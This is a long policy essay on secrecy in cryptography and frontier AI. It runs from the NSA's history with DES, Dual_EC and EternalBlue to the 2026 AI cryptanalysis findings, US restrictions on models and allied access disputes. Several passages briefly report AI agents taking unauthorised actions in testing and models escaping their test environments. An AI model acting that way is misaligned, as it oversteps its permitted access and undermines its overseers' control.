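Officials weigh the two aims in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public must submit it to a secretariat that the NSA runs. The other agencies have five working days to say whether the flaw matters to them. They then discuss whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw secret for use in spying, police work or military operations. They consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how useful the flaw is to the government, and how likely others are to find it. If they cannot agree, a board of officials from about ten departments and agencies votes. Each year, the board must reconsider any flaws it has kept secret.

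Estimates of how often somebody else finds a secret flaw vary widely. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws in a year. At that rate, they would find about a quarter within five years (1 − 0.943⁵). Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put the yearly figure at 15–20%, which would mean more than half in five years.

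The NSA said in 2015 that it had told manufacturers about more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. In its first public count, for fiscal 2023, the government reported 39 disclosures but not the number of flaws it kept. Agencies can also leave out flaws they obtained under a confidentiality agreement with a foreign partner or a private seller. Officials wrote the rules with product flaws in mind, and it is unclear whether they applied the rules to the mathematical weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026.

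### A stronger cipher with a shorter key

In the early 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, wanted a cipher for civilian use. IBM offered a design, and the bureau asked the NSA to examine it. The result became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, in 1977. Critics objected that nobody would explain how the designers had chosen the tables at the centre of the cipher, and that the key was only 56 bits long.

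The critics were wrong to suspect the tables. Around 1990, two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful new way to attack ciphers and found that DES resisted it unusually well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained in 1994 that his team had known about the attack by 1974, designed the tables to withstand it, and kept quiet after talking to the NSA. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency worked with IBM to strengthen the tables, though IBM's staff later disagreed about how much the NSA had contributed.

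They were right about the key. According to the same history, the NSA tried to get IBM to cut it from 64 bits to 48, and the two settled on 56. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possibilities (about 72 quadrillion), 1/256 as many as a 64-bit key. In 1977 the Stanford cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could search them all in less than a day. Few organizations besides the NSA could have afforded one.

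If computing power for a given price doubles every 18 months, the eight lost bits shortened the cipher's useful life by about 12 years. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that found a DES key in 56 hours.

In 1978, a Senate committee cleared the NSA of tampering with DES. But it had investigated in secret, so its conclusion did little to persuade cryptographers who could not see the evidence.

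### Asking researchers to submit their papers

By the late 1970s academics were researching codes, which had once been almost entirely a government subject. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device. He could have gone to prison for discussing his own invention. After public protests, officials withdrew the order within months.

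The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then proposed talks. In 1981, a committee of academics and government representatives recommended a voluntary system in which researchers would send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory panel would hear disagreements, but authors would remain free to publish whatever they liked. Davida, who sat on the committee, dissented because he thought the case for any restriction was weak.

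The system did little harm to the field, mainly because researchers could ignore it. A single person could also defeat a request by releasing the paper. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle, and the company agreed. Someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review found in 2026 that for several decades there had been no push to regulate basic research in cryptography. The requests of late 2026 have reopened the question of whether to regulate it.

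### The Clipper chip and export-grade encryption

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. The NSA had designed its cipher and kept it secret. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so police with a warrant could combine the halves and listen to a call.

Officials let five outside cryptographers study the secret cipher. The cryptographers reported that it was sound, but their report did not cover the rest of the chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could bypass the part that gave the government access. Few people bought the phones, and the project ended within a few years. The episode shows that cleared experts can check a secret design without revealing it, but that their approval covers only the parts they see.

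Meanwhile, American companies needed a licence to export strong encryption, which the government classed as a weapon. Software makers commonly sold a version with 40-bit keys abroad and one with 128-bit keys at home. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke the export version of Netscape's browser encryption in eight days with borrowed computers. The government relaxed most of the limits in January 2000.

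But many websites went on supporting the weak version, often without their owners' knowledge. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still exploit it against modern browsers. More than a third of the encrypted websites they scanned were vulnerable, including the NSA's own. Officials had weakened the products to spy on foreigners, but Americans were also at risk 15 years after the limits ended.

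### Dual_EC and EternalBlue

Encryption depends on random numbers that an enemy cannot guess. In 2006 NIST approved several ways of generating them, including Dual_EC, which the NSA had written. The next year two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever had chosen Dual_EC's constants might know a secret that let them predict its output, but NIST kept the method.

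In September 2013, newspapers reported from Snowden's documents that the NSA had worked to weaken commercial encryption and had written the standard for Dual_EC, a random number generator, with that in mind. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the agency to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST removed Dual_EC from its recommendations in 2014, and its outside advisers urged it to hire more cryptographers so that it could reject the NSA's advice.

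Others may exploit a weakness that an agency intends only for itself. In December 2015 the firewall maker Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in its products. Researchers discovered that an intruder had replaced one of the constants in the Dual_EC generator, probably to spy on Juniper's customers.

EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, caused much more damage. The agency had used it for more than five years, former officials told The Washington Post. It warned Microsoft only after learning that the tool had been stolen, and the company released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April. The WannaCry attack used it in May and forced English hospitals to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The patch protected hospitals that had installed it, but because the NSA had waited to warn Microsoft, they had only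 two months to do so.

The NSA then changed some of its habits. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in the part of Windows that handles encryption. According to Gizmodo's *Stop What You're Doing and Update Windows Right Now*, this was the first time Microsoft had publicly credited the agency with finding a flaw. Anne Neuberger, the NSA's head of cybersecurity, said the agency wanted to build trust with outside specialists.

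### What the AI companies found in 2026

Experts have long expected quantum computers to break much of today's encryption. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a faster move to post-quantum methods that should withstand them, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for some uses of the government's most valuable systems (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, 2026). The NSA announced its own measures for military and intelligence networks on 1 October. VandeHei reported that officials and AI companies had been talking privately since the summer about a separate danger.

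The public learned of it in a confusing order. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that AI companies were almost certainly keeping important discoveries about encryption to themselves. Five days later Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Its unreleased models had found a theoretical weakness that did not threaten keys of the size in use. More than 20 outside cryptographers confirmed that it fell far short of breaking the standards. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes how people concluded that the earlier fears were overblown.

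On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued their joint warning about encryption already in use. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reported an American official as saying that the discoveries behind the warning were not the work Anthropic had just published. The agencies did not name the affected systems. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reported that the agencies expected criminals and foreign adversaries to have similar AI abilities eventually.

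The NSA also published technical guidance telling operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove many common encryption methods. According to Sen's *NSA says AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, the guidance gave no indication that anyone had broken those methods. That evening eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, supported the call to upgrade. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," in a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. He said he could not give all the details.

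The NSA's own announcement that day sounded more alarming than the joint warning. Steve Povolny, of the security company Exabeam, told ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* that the two statements were "answering different questions", because spies collect encrypted messages now in the hope of reading them later. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, has a simple formula for that problem. Let x be the number of years the information must stay secret, y the years an upgrade will take, and z the years until somebody can break the old encryption. The information is at risk if

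x + y > z

If a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years and upgrading its encryption takes five years, the old encryption has to stay secure for 25 years. So the NSA can reasonably urge a quick upgrade even if nobody can break the old encryption today.

Markets still had a bad week, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the administration and the companies were coordinating their messages to calm people. OpenAI and Anthropic issued their joint statement on 5 December, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. In the statement, which OpenAI published, the companies said they had found the mathematical weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government and had consulted it about what to disclose. They withheld their methods and the exact dates, and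 promised to upgrade their own systems by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

Not all of the story rests on evidence this good:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in some encryption now in use | The US agencies, OpenAI and Anthropic, on the record |
| The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards | OpenAI and Anthropic, on the record |
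| The discovery is new and valid | A British official, quoted by the Financial Times |
| The NSA asked for a pause or limits on the research | Unnamed sources in several news reports |
| Google also reported progress, to a lesser extent | VandeHei, without a named source |
| The companies could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power | VandeHei, without a named source |

The British official is Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of the National Cyber Security Centre. He too saw "no immediate danger", according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. The centre is part of GCHQ, a close partner of the NSA, so his support is less independent than a university cryptographer's would be.

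### The request to pause

News organisations disagree about what the NSA wanted. The New York Times reported that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The Financial Times described a choice between pausing the research and limiting it to small teams, according to Sabah's *NSA’dan OpenAI ve Anthropic’e şifreleme molası talebi* (2026). HeadTopics, also relaying the Financial Times, adds that those teams would coordinate closely with the agency. VandeHei attributed the request to the administration without naming the NSA, and also reported that officials had held back several models.

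The NSA did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP, and the companies' joint statement neither confirmed nor denied the request. AFP took the statement to mean that the companies were still running encryption tests. That is plausible, but the statement described their general practice, and they had also restricted access to the findings, which would fit the version of the request involving small teams. Reports from several newspapers with good sources make it very likely that the NSA asked for something. The exact request matters because limiting dangerous work to a few people is much less of a burden than stopping it.

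The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft. A stolen AI model needs powerful computers to run, but a mathematical discovery may fit in a short document. VandeHei reported that intelligence officials feared China would steal the work. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) says the Financial Times had found that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or slightly below the third of five levels on RAND's security scale. Companies at that level can resist ordinary criminals but not a foreign state. If they cannot protect a discovery, they may do more harm by making it than by waiting.

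The NSA could draw another argument from Mosca's formula. Faster upgrades reduce y, but they don't protect messages that spies have already copied. Those messages stay secret only as long as nobody learns to break the old encryption, and a pause might delay that discovery.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, objects that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic cited her in their statement. Both companies have an interest in continuing their research, but her point is a good one if rivals are close behind. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other. If they found the same one, that would be strong evidence that a third company could find it too, but they have not disclosed whether they did.

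Past secrets about encryption lasted for years. It took the public about 16 years longer than IBM to discover the attack that DES resisted. GCHQ worked out public-key encryption, the kind that protects web connections, in the early 1970s, and American academics reinvented it by 1977. AI models will probably shorten such leads, since any company with a strong enough model can use it on the same problem.

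A pause would also stop people from testing the replacements. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued in July 2026 that "this could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", meaning codebreaking (quoted in Willison, 2026). The world is choosing new encryption standards, and it is better to find a bad one now than after every bank has installed it. Anthropic's November papers lowered confidence in one family of lattice methods and raised it in another, which people choosing a standard need to know. The outside cryptographers who reviewed the papers asked AI companies to report their failed attacks too, because a failed attack is evidence that a system is strong.

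On the public evidence, the NSA had good reason to ask for fewer people and better security around the specific discovery. Its case for halting all cryptography research was much weaker, as a halt would have delayed the defenders it was telling to hurry. Green was writing about research that everyone can read, so his argument gives less support to tests whose results companies keep private.

### What recurs from the older cases

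In the 1970s IBM kept quiet about an attack after talking to the NSA, and in 2026 AI companies consulted the government on what to reveal. Outsiders couldn't tell in either case whether withholding information served the public. Companies' actions can also give away what is being kept secret. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from one common type of encryption, so anyone trying to guess the discovery could look at what large companies were replacing first.

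As in 1981, the agency made a request that researchers could legally refuse, while the government had stronger powers it could use. Academics in 1981 remembered the secrecy orders of 1978, just as OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 remembered the Commerce Department's June letter. But two large companies seeking government contracts are much easier to persuade than hundreds of professors, so a voluntary request probably has more influence now.

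The NSA behaved better in 2026 in one important respect. It warned the public within months, sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei, whereas it had used EternalBlue for more than five years. It also told people to adopt stronger encryption, which it had spent much of the 1990s trying to limit. Part of the difference may be that private companies discovered the weaknesses, so the agency could not count on keeping them secret. Nobody outside the government knows whether it used them for spying before the warning.

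After Dual_EC, some cryptographers are bound to ask whether the NSA's recommended replacements are sound. They have more reason to trust these, because NIST chose the main post-quantum methods in an open competition that began in 2016, and academics from many countries attacked the entries. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's papers still recommended hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid still protects users if one method is flawed, whether the flaw is an honest mistake or a dishonest adviser recommended the method knowing about it. The NSA had said in earlier guidance for sensitive government networks that it would not require hybrids.

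## Why might allies set different thresholds?

Allied governments can examine the same model and still disagree about whether to restrict it. They may have seen different evidence, expect different losses from an attack, work under different laws or have different businesses to protect. Even the countries that share the most intelligence have disagreed, notably over the Chinese company Huawei, so secrecy, which gets most of the attention, doesn't explain every disagreement. A bigger difference in 2026 is that the United States can make American developers switch off their models for the whole world, while its allies can only ask for access to be restored.

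### What allies may see

The closest intelligence partnership is the Five Eyes, made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It grew out of a 1946 agreement between American and British codebreakers. The partners exchange much of what they intercept, but markings on each report limit who can read it. "NOFORN", short for "not releasable to foreign nationals", keeps an American report from every other government, including Britain's. "REL TO USA, FVEY" lets all five partners read it. "ORCON", for "originator controlled", means a reader must get permission from the agency that wrote the report before passing it on.

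Suppose the NSA learns from an intercepted call that a foreign service is using a particular model to attack power grids. If the agency marks the report NOFORN, British officials won't learn of the threat until Washington acts. If it sends GCHQ a copy under originator control, a British analyst can read it but needs the NSA's permission to show it to the AI Security Institute, a minister's lawyers or a French colleague. The NSA could also add a "tearline", a vaguer version that partners can share more widely.

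Allies can make up for some of this by testing the model themselves, unless Washington withholds it too. At a July 2026 meeting of national AI safety institutes in Seoul, delegates asked for earlier access to relevant American government information before any similar restriction, according to *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026).

### Who does the assessing

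Countries also differ in whether the people who defend networks work for the people who break into them.

| | Cyber defence body | Intercepts foreign communications | Same organisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | National Cyber Security Centre | GCHQ | Yes |
| Australia | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Australian Signals Directorate | Yes |
| Canada | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Communications Security Establishment | Yes |
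| New Zealand | National Cyber Security Centre | Government Communications Security Bureau | Yes |
| United States | CISA, and the NSA for classified and military systems | NSA | Partly |
| France | ANSSI | DGSE | No |
| Germany | BSI | BND | No |
| European Union | ENISA, mainly an adviser | None | No |

Britain's cyber defenders are part of GCHQ, so they can use its intelligence without asking another agency, but a company that reports a flaw to them is also telling a spy agency. France's cyber agency, ANSSI, was created in 2009 under an office that serves the prime minister, while the country's foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, belongs to the armed forces ministry. Germany's BSI grew out of the cipher office of the BND, the foreign intelligence service, but has been separate since 1991 and answers to the interior ministry. It now has to get secret warnings from the BND, partly through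 a joint centre they share with the police and others.

Britain also has the AI Security Institute, which is outside GCHQ and publishes results. In August its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain can therefore hold a secret assessment of a model and publish a separate one, which outsiders can at least check against other tests. But the institute cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) pointed out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

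The EU's AI Office can demand information and access, but it has no intelligence service. Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, national security is the "sole responsibility" of each member state. Article 2 of the AI Act accordingly exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and does not affect member states' national security powers. The EU has a small intelligence analysis centre, but it depends on what national services choose to share. If Germany's foreign intelligence service learned that hackers had stripped the safeguards from a model on sale across Europe, German officials would decide whether to tell the AI Office.

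The office doesn't always hear about ordinary incidents promptly either. In November Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said it had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the companies had filed the reports the Act requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The Commission still did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

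### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes countries' cyber defence bodies issued a joint warning about frontier AI. Five of the six signatories work for signals intelligence agencies, and the sixth was the acting director of CISA. They expected frontier models to exceed industry predictions and to change both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, 2026).

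They advised company boards to connect fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace software that its maker no longer supports, limit who can log in to important systems, and rehearse for a breach. They admitted that "these actions are not new". They also urged defenders to use AI themselves. On that day, Anthropic's two strongest models had been offline for ten days because of an order from one of the five governments.

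The officials agreed about the danger and what companies should do. They did not mention how capable a model must be before a government acts, who should decide, or whether partners should receive restricted models. The five governments may have agreed on those points in private, but how the United States treated Britain over the following months suggests they had not.

### Which losses does a government count?

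Two governments that agree on the odds of an attack can still disagree about a restriction, like the agency and the regulator in the earlier example. The one with more to lose from an attack should act at a lower probability. A country's power over the developer matters even more. When the Commerce Department orders a company in San Francisco to stop offering a model, the order can affect every user in the world. If Britain alone barred the same model, British hospitals would lose a useful tool while hackers elsewhere could still use it. An ally acting alone prevents hardly any of the loss, so it would need to be very sure of an attack before a ban made sense. It has a much stronger reason to test the model early and repair its own systems than to ban it.

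A restriction also gives defenders less time if other models are close behind. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior official at Britain's AI Security Institute, said in June that open-source models might be only five to seven months behind the leading systems. Defenders benefit from those months only if they have the restricted model or something nearly as good. Two British government pilots with frontier AI have found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A British department that had to wait for an open model would get it at about the same time as hackers.

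### What the law allows

A government can apply only a threshold that its law lets it enforce. The Commerce Department could act against Anthropic within a day, with no public evidence. The European Commission must rely on Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, which set out when it can request information and test a model. The defence think tank RUSI, in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, sees these published powers as the main contrast with the classified threshold in the June executive order.

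Published powers can also discourage cooperation. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator that can penalise them. Britain's institute has had more success getting access, partly because it cannot penalise them. Newsit, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January over last summer's escapes. The Act exempts some research activity, so the Commission would probably have to argue that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their internal work.

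A member state might try to avoid these limits by restricting a model on its own national security grounds. But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in a case about British intelligence agencies collecting phone records, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. A French ban on a commercial model could therefore face a challenge under EU law, and French judges might want evidence of the security risk.

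### Allied reactions to the June restriction

The June restriction treated allies and adversaries alike. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that it covered foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in partner countries. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* found that some early users kept the older Mythos Preview, including American security firms but not a European agency. The order did not appear to settle who could keep the preview, so Anthropic seems to have decided case by case.

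Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied the White House for a British exemption. One unnamed source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, and administration officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply worldwide, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The officials' prediction proved right on 30 June. In Australia, the *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) urged Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to act.

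The European Commission accepted that the models raised serious security concerns. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, objected to the US export controls, saying they "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Virkkunen argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

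Commercial interests are easy to see in these reactions. Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, warned that British companies that build on American models would fall a step behind their American rivals if such blocks became frequent. French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, France's own model developer. RUSI reported that a group including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK planned a "fully sovereign" British model. Companies that hope to replace American suppliers gain from alarm about them, though the alarm may still be justified.

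The University of Surrey recommends that Britain negotiate access guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A contract would give little protection, because a supplier can hardly be blamed for obeying its own government. If the American government had made the promise itself, an official who wanted to cut Britain off would at least have to consider the damage to relations. Other countries may prefer models that no government can withdraw. RUSI points to Singapore, whose national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model family. If allies did the same, an American threshold would have no effect on the models they used.

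### Who in Europe has been given Mythos?

Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview in April 2026, well before any EU body had access. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, obtained Mythos 5 only in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that negotiations took five months and that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, that ENISA lacked.

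In August, CNBC cited two people who said that organisations now need US government approval to join Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. If CNBC's sources are right, the US government presumably agreed to ENISA's access.

Britain's position then worsened. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute first, which the Financial Times said had not happened before with a major model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the institute had said in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep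 new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior American official explained the request partly by saying "because they're American companies", and added that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners. The second reason has some merit, since a new model may find flaws in software that the US government uses, and limiting access reduces the chance of theft. But British hospitals and ministries run much of the same software, and the NSA already shares far more sensitive material with GCHQ. The official also described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model. The British institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month, which fits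 such a policy only if the Americans had finished their own review first. They may have, since OpenAI had also submitted Astra to them.

Access returned after 17 days. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list them all, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

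Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects access to shrink again. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see foreign testing as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal is evidence against his prediction for now, but ministers had to win the access back and could not rely on published criteria.

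### Huawei and 5G

The dispute over Huawei, which makes equipment for telephone networks, shows how the four causes interact. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where staff with British security clearances examined its products under GCHQ's supervision. An oversight board reported each year, and in 2019 it could offer only limited assurance that the equipment was safe, because Huawei's software was badly engineered. The National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

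Australia barred suppliers like Huawei from its 5G mobile networks in August 2018. Mike Burgess, who ran its signals intelligence agency, argued that 5G would blur the line between a network's sensitive core and the masts and antennas at its edge, so a threat to any part would threaten the whole network. British experts thought engineers could still keep the core and edge separate. The two countries disagreed about this engineering question even though both had access to Five Eyes intelligence and both had cyber defenders inside a signals intelligence agency.

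On 28 January 2020 the British government decided it could manage the risk of using Huawei equipment in Britain's telecoms network. It excluded Huawei from the core and from sites near nuclear plants and military bases, and limited the company to 35% of the rest of the network. The United States had urged a complete ban and warned that it might reconsider how it shared intelligence. In May the Commerce Department began requiring chipmakers anywhere to get a licence before using American technology to make chips Huawei had designed.

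The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that Huawei would have to switch to unfamiliar components whose security British experts could not vouch for. On 14 July the government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of 2020 and ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027. Ministers estimated that the January and July decisions together would delay 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

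American sanctions led Britain to reverse its assessment of Huawei by changing the product under review, without changing Britain's view of China. No new public evidence of Chinese spying explained the reversal. Politics also mattered, since 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei in March, but the technical reason was real.

Other allies differed in when and how strictly they restricted Huawei. France let operators keep some Huawei equipment under licences lasting three to eight years. Canada waited until May 2022 to announce a ban. Germany, where operators relied heavily on Huawei and carmakers sold a great deal in China, reached an agreement with its operators only in July 2024, with deadlines in 2026 and 2029. EU governments agreed a common set of recommended measures in January 2020, but by June 2023 only ten member states had used them to restrict or exclude Huawei and its Chinese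 rival ZTE. The Five Eyes took almost four years to reach roughly the same policy, so sharing intelligence was evidently not enough to produce agreement, and costs and dependence explain more of the delay.

In 2020 the United States had to control the chips inside a Chinese product to influence its allies, but with an American model it only has to write to the developer. British or French officials judging whether a hospital should rely on such a model now have to consider the chance that the United States will withdraw it, as well as the chance of an attack.

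### Sharing a list without sharing decisions

On 1 December 2026 several EU digital ministers called for more international cooperation on controlling AI. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wanted the EU to promote an international agreement, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Governments already have such an agreement for other sensitive technology, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996 and has 42 member countries. Its members keep a common list of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and update it by consensus.

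Each member then writes the list into its own law and decides for itself whether to grant a licence. If Germany refuses to let a company sell a listed item to a particular buyer, Italy can still approve the same sale. When a member approves an essentially identical sale within three years of another's refusal, it should tell the others within 60 days. This discourages members from approving sales that others have refused.

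Allies can put even a shared list into effect at different times. In 2013 the members added software for breaking into computers, along with related technology, to the list. The EU applied the new controls from the end of 2014. When the Commerce Department proposed its version in 2015, security researchers protested that it would stop them from sharing information across borders about security flaws. American negotiators won exemptions for that work in 2017, and the American rules took effect in March 2022, more than seven years after Europe's.

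A similar list for AI could specify what kinds of hacking ability justify control, and each government could still weigh the losses and commercial costs for itself. The list would also give companies notice. Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, told SC Magazine UK that export controls on goods such as chips generally set out restrictions in advance, whereas the order to Anthropic came with little warning.

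But Wassenaar is too slow for AI models that may be obsolete within a year, and Russia, as a member, can block any addition. Because of Russia's veto, the United States and several allies have since 2024 adopted matching controls on some quantum and chipmaking technology outside the arrangement. The Commerce Department lets companies export many of those items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent rules. Similar controls on AI could offer Britain or France the same exemption, which the June letter to Anthropic did not.

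## How could secret evidence and stable rules be combined?

A regulator can publish a rule and restrict only the details that would help an attacker. American regulators do this for nuclear plants and have moved towards it for pipelines. Several AI proposals resemble these arrangements, though frontier models change far faster than power plants.

### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the civilian agency that licenses American nuclear plants, makes every plant prepare for a "design basis threat", a hypothetical attack that its guards must be able to defeat. The commission's public regulations describe the attack in general terms. The attackers are well trained and willing to die. They have automatic weapons and possibly a vehicle bomb, an employee may be helping them, and they may attack the plant's computers. The commission keeps the number of attackers, their exact weapons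 and the size of the bomb in separate documents that few people are allowed to read.

For power plants, these documents are restricted but not classified. A plant's security manager has to pass a background check and need the information for the job, but does not need a security clearance. The manager can work out how many guards to hire without seeing any intelligence. Someone who stole the documents would learn what the plants are ready for, but not how the government learned of a particular plot.

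A mock attack force tests each plant at least every three years. The commission reports the results to Congress every year in a secret version and a public one.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the commission acted before taking comments. In April 2003 it ordered plants to prepare for a stronger attack within 18 months, but it did not publish the final rule until March 2007. Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the rule in court because it did not require plants to defend themselves against aircraft. The judges upheld the rule in 2009, but Public Citizen had been able to make its case without any restricted document, because anyone could see that the published text left aircraft out.

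Choices inside the restricted documents are harder to challenge. Auditors from the Government Accountability Office, who could read them, reported in 2006 that the commissioners had removed some weapons their staff had recommended. The industry had objected to the staff's draft. The auditors warned that the list might appear to reflect what companies thought reasonable to defend against rather than what terrorists might do. The White House's AI framework could have the same weakness, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft the public has never seen.

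An AI version could publicly require a model's safeguards to withstand a skilled attacker with limited time and money. A restricted annex for developers would specify the hours and dollars. Officials would have to revise that annex much more often than the nuclear one, and each revision could surprise a company about to release a model.

### Pipelines

In May 2021 criminals broke into the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security, had until then relied on voluntary guidelines. Three weeks after the attack it ordered about 100 operators to report hacks within 12 hours.

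In July 2021 the TSA issued a second directive that prescribed technical measures in detail. It restricted the text as "sensitive security information", another category that does not require a clearance, so operators could read it but the public could not. Operators complained that the measures suited office computers better than the machines that control pumps and valves, which cannot easily be stopped to install an update.

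A year later the TSA published a new version that set outcomes instead. For example, an operator must be able to keep its pipeline running safely when hackers are inside its office network. The operator chooses the method and submits a plan for approval. The text is of little help to hackers, because a requirement to separate two networks does not reveal which companies have failed to do so. In November 2024 the TSA proposed a permanent rule for pipelines and railways and invited public comments.

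The law lets the TSA issue such directives immediately, but they lapse after 90 days unless a board of senior officials ratifies them. The board approved the pipeline directives, and the TSA renewed them for about a year at a time. The regular end dates led officials to review and improve the text. But more than three years passed between the first directive and the proposed rule, and officials alone decided on the renewals.

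### What the AI companies signed and what they want

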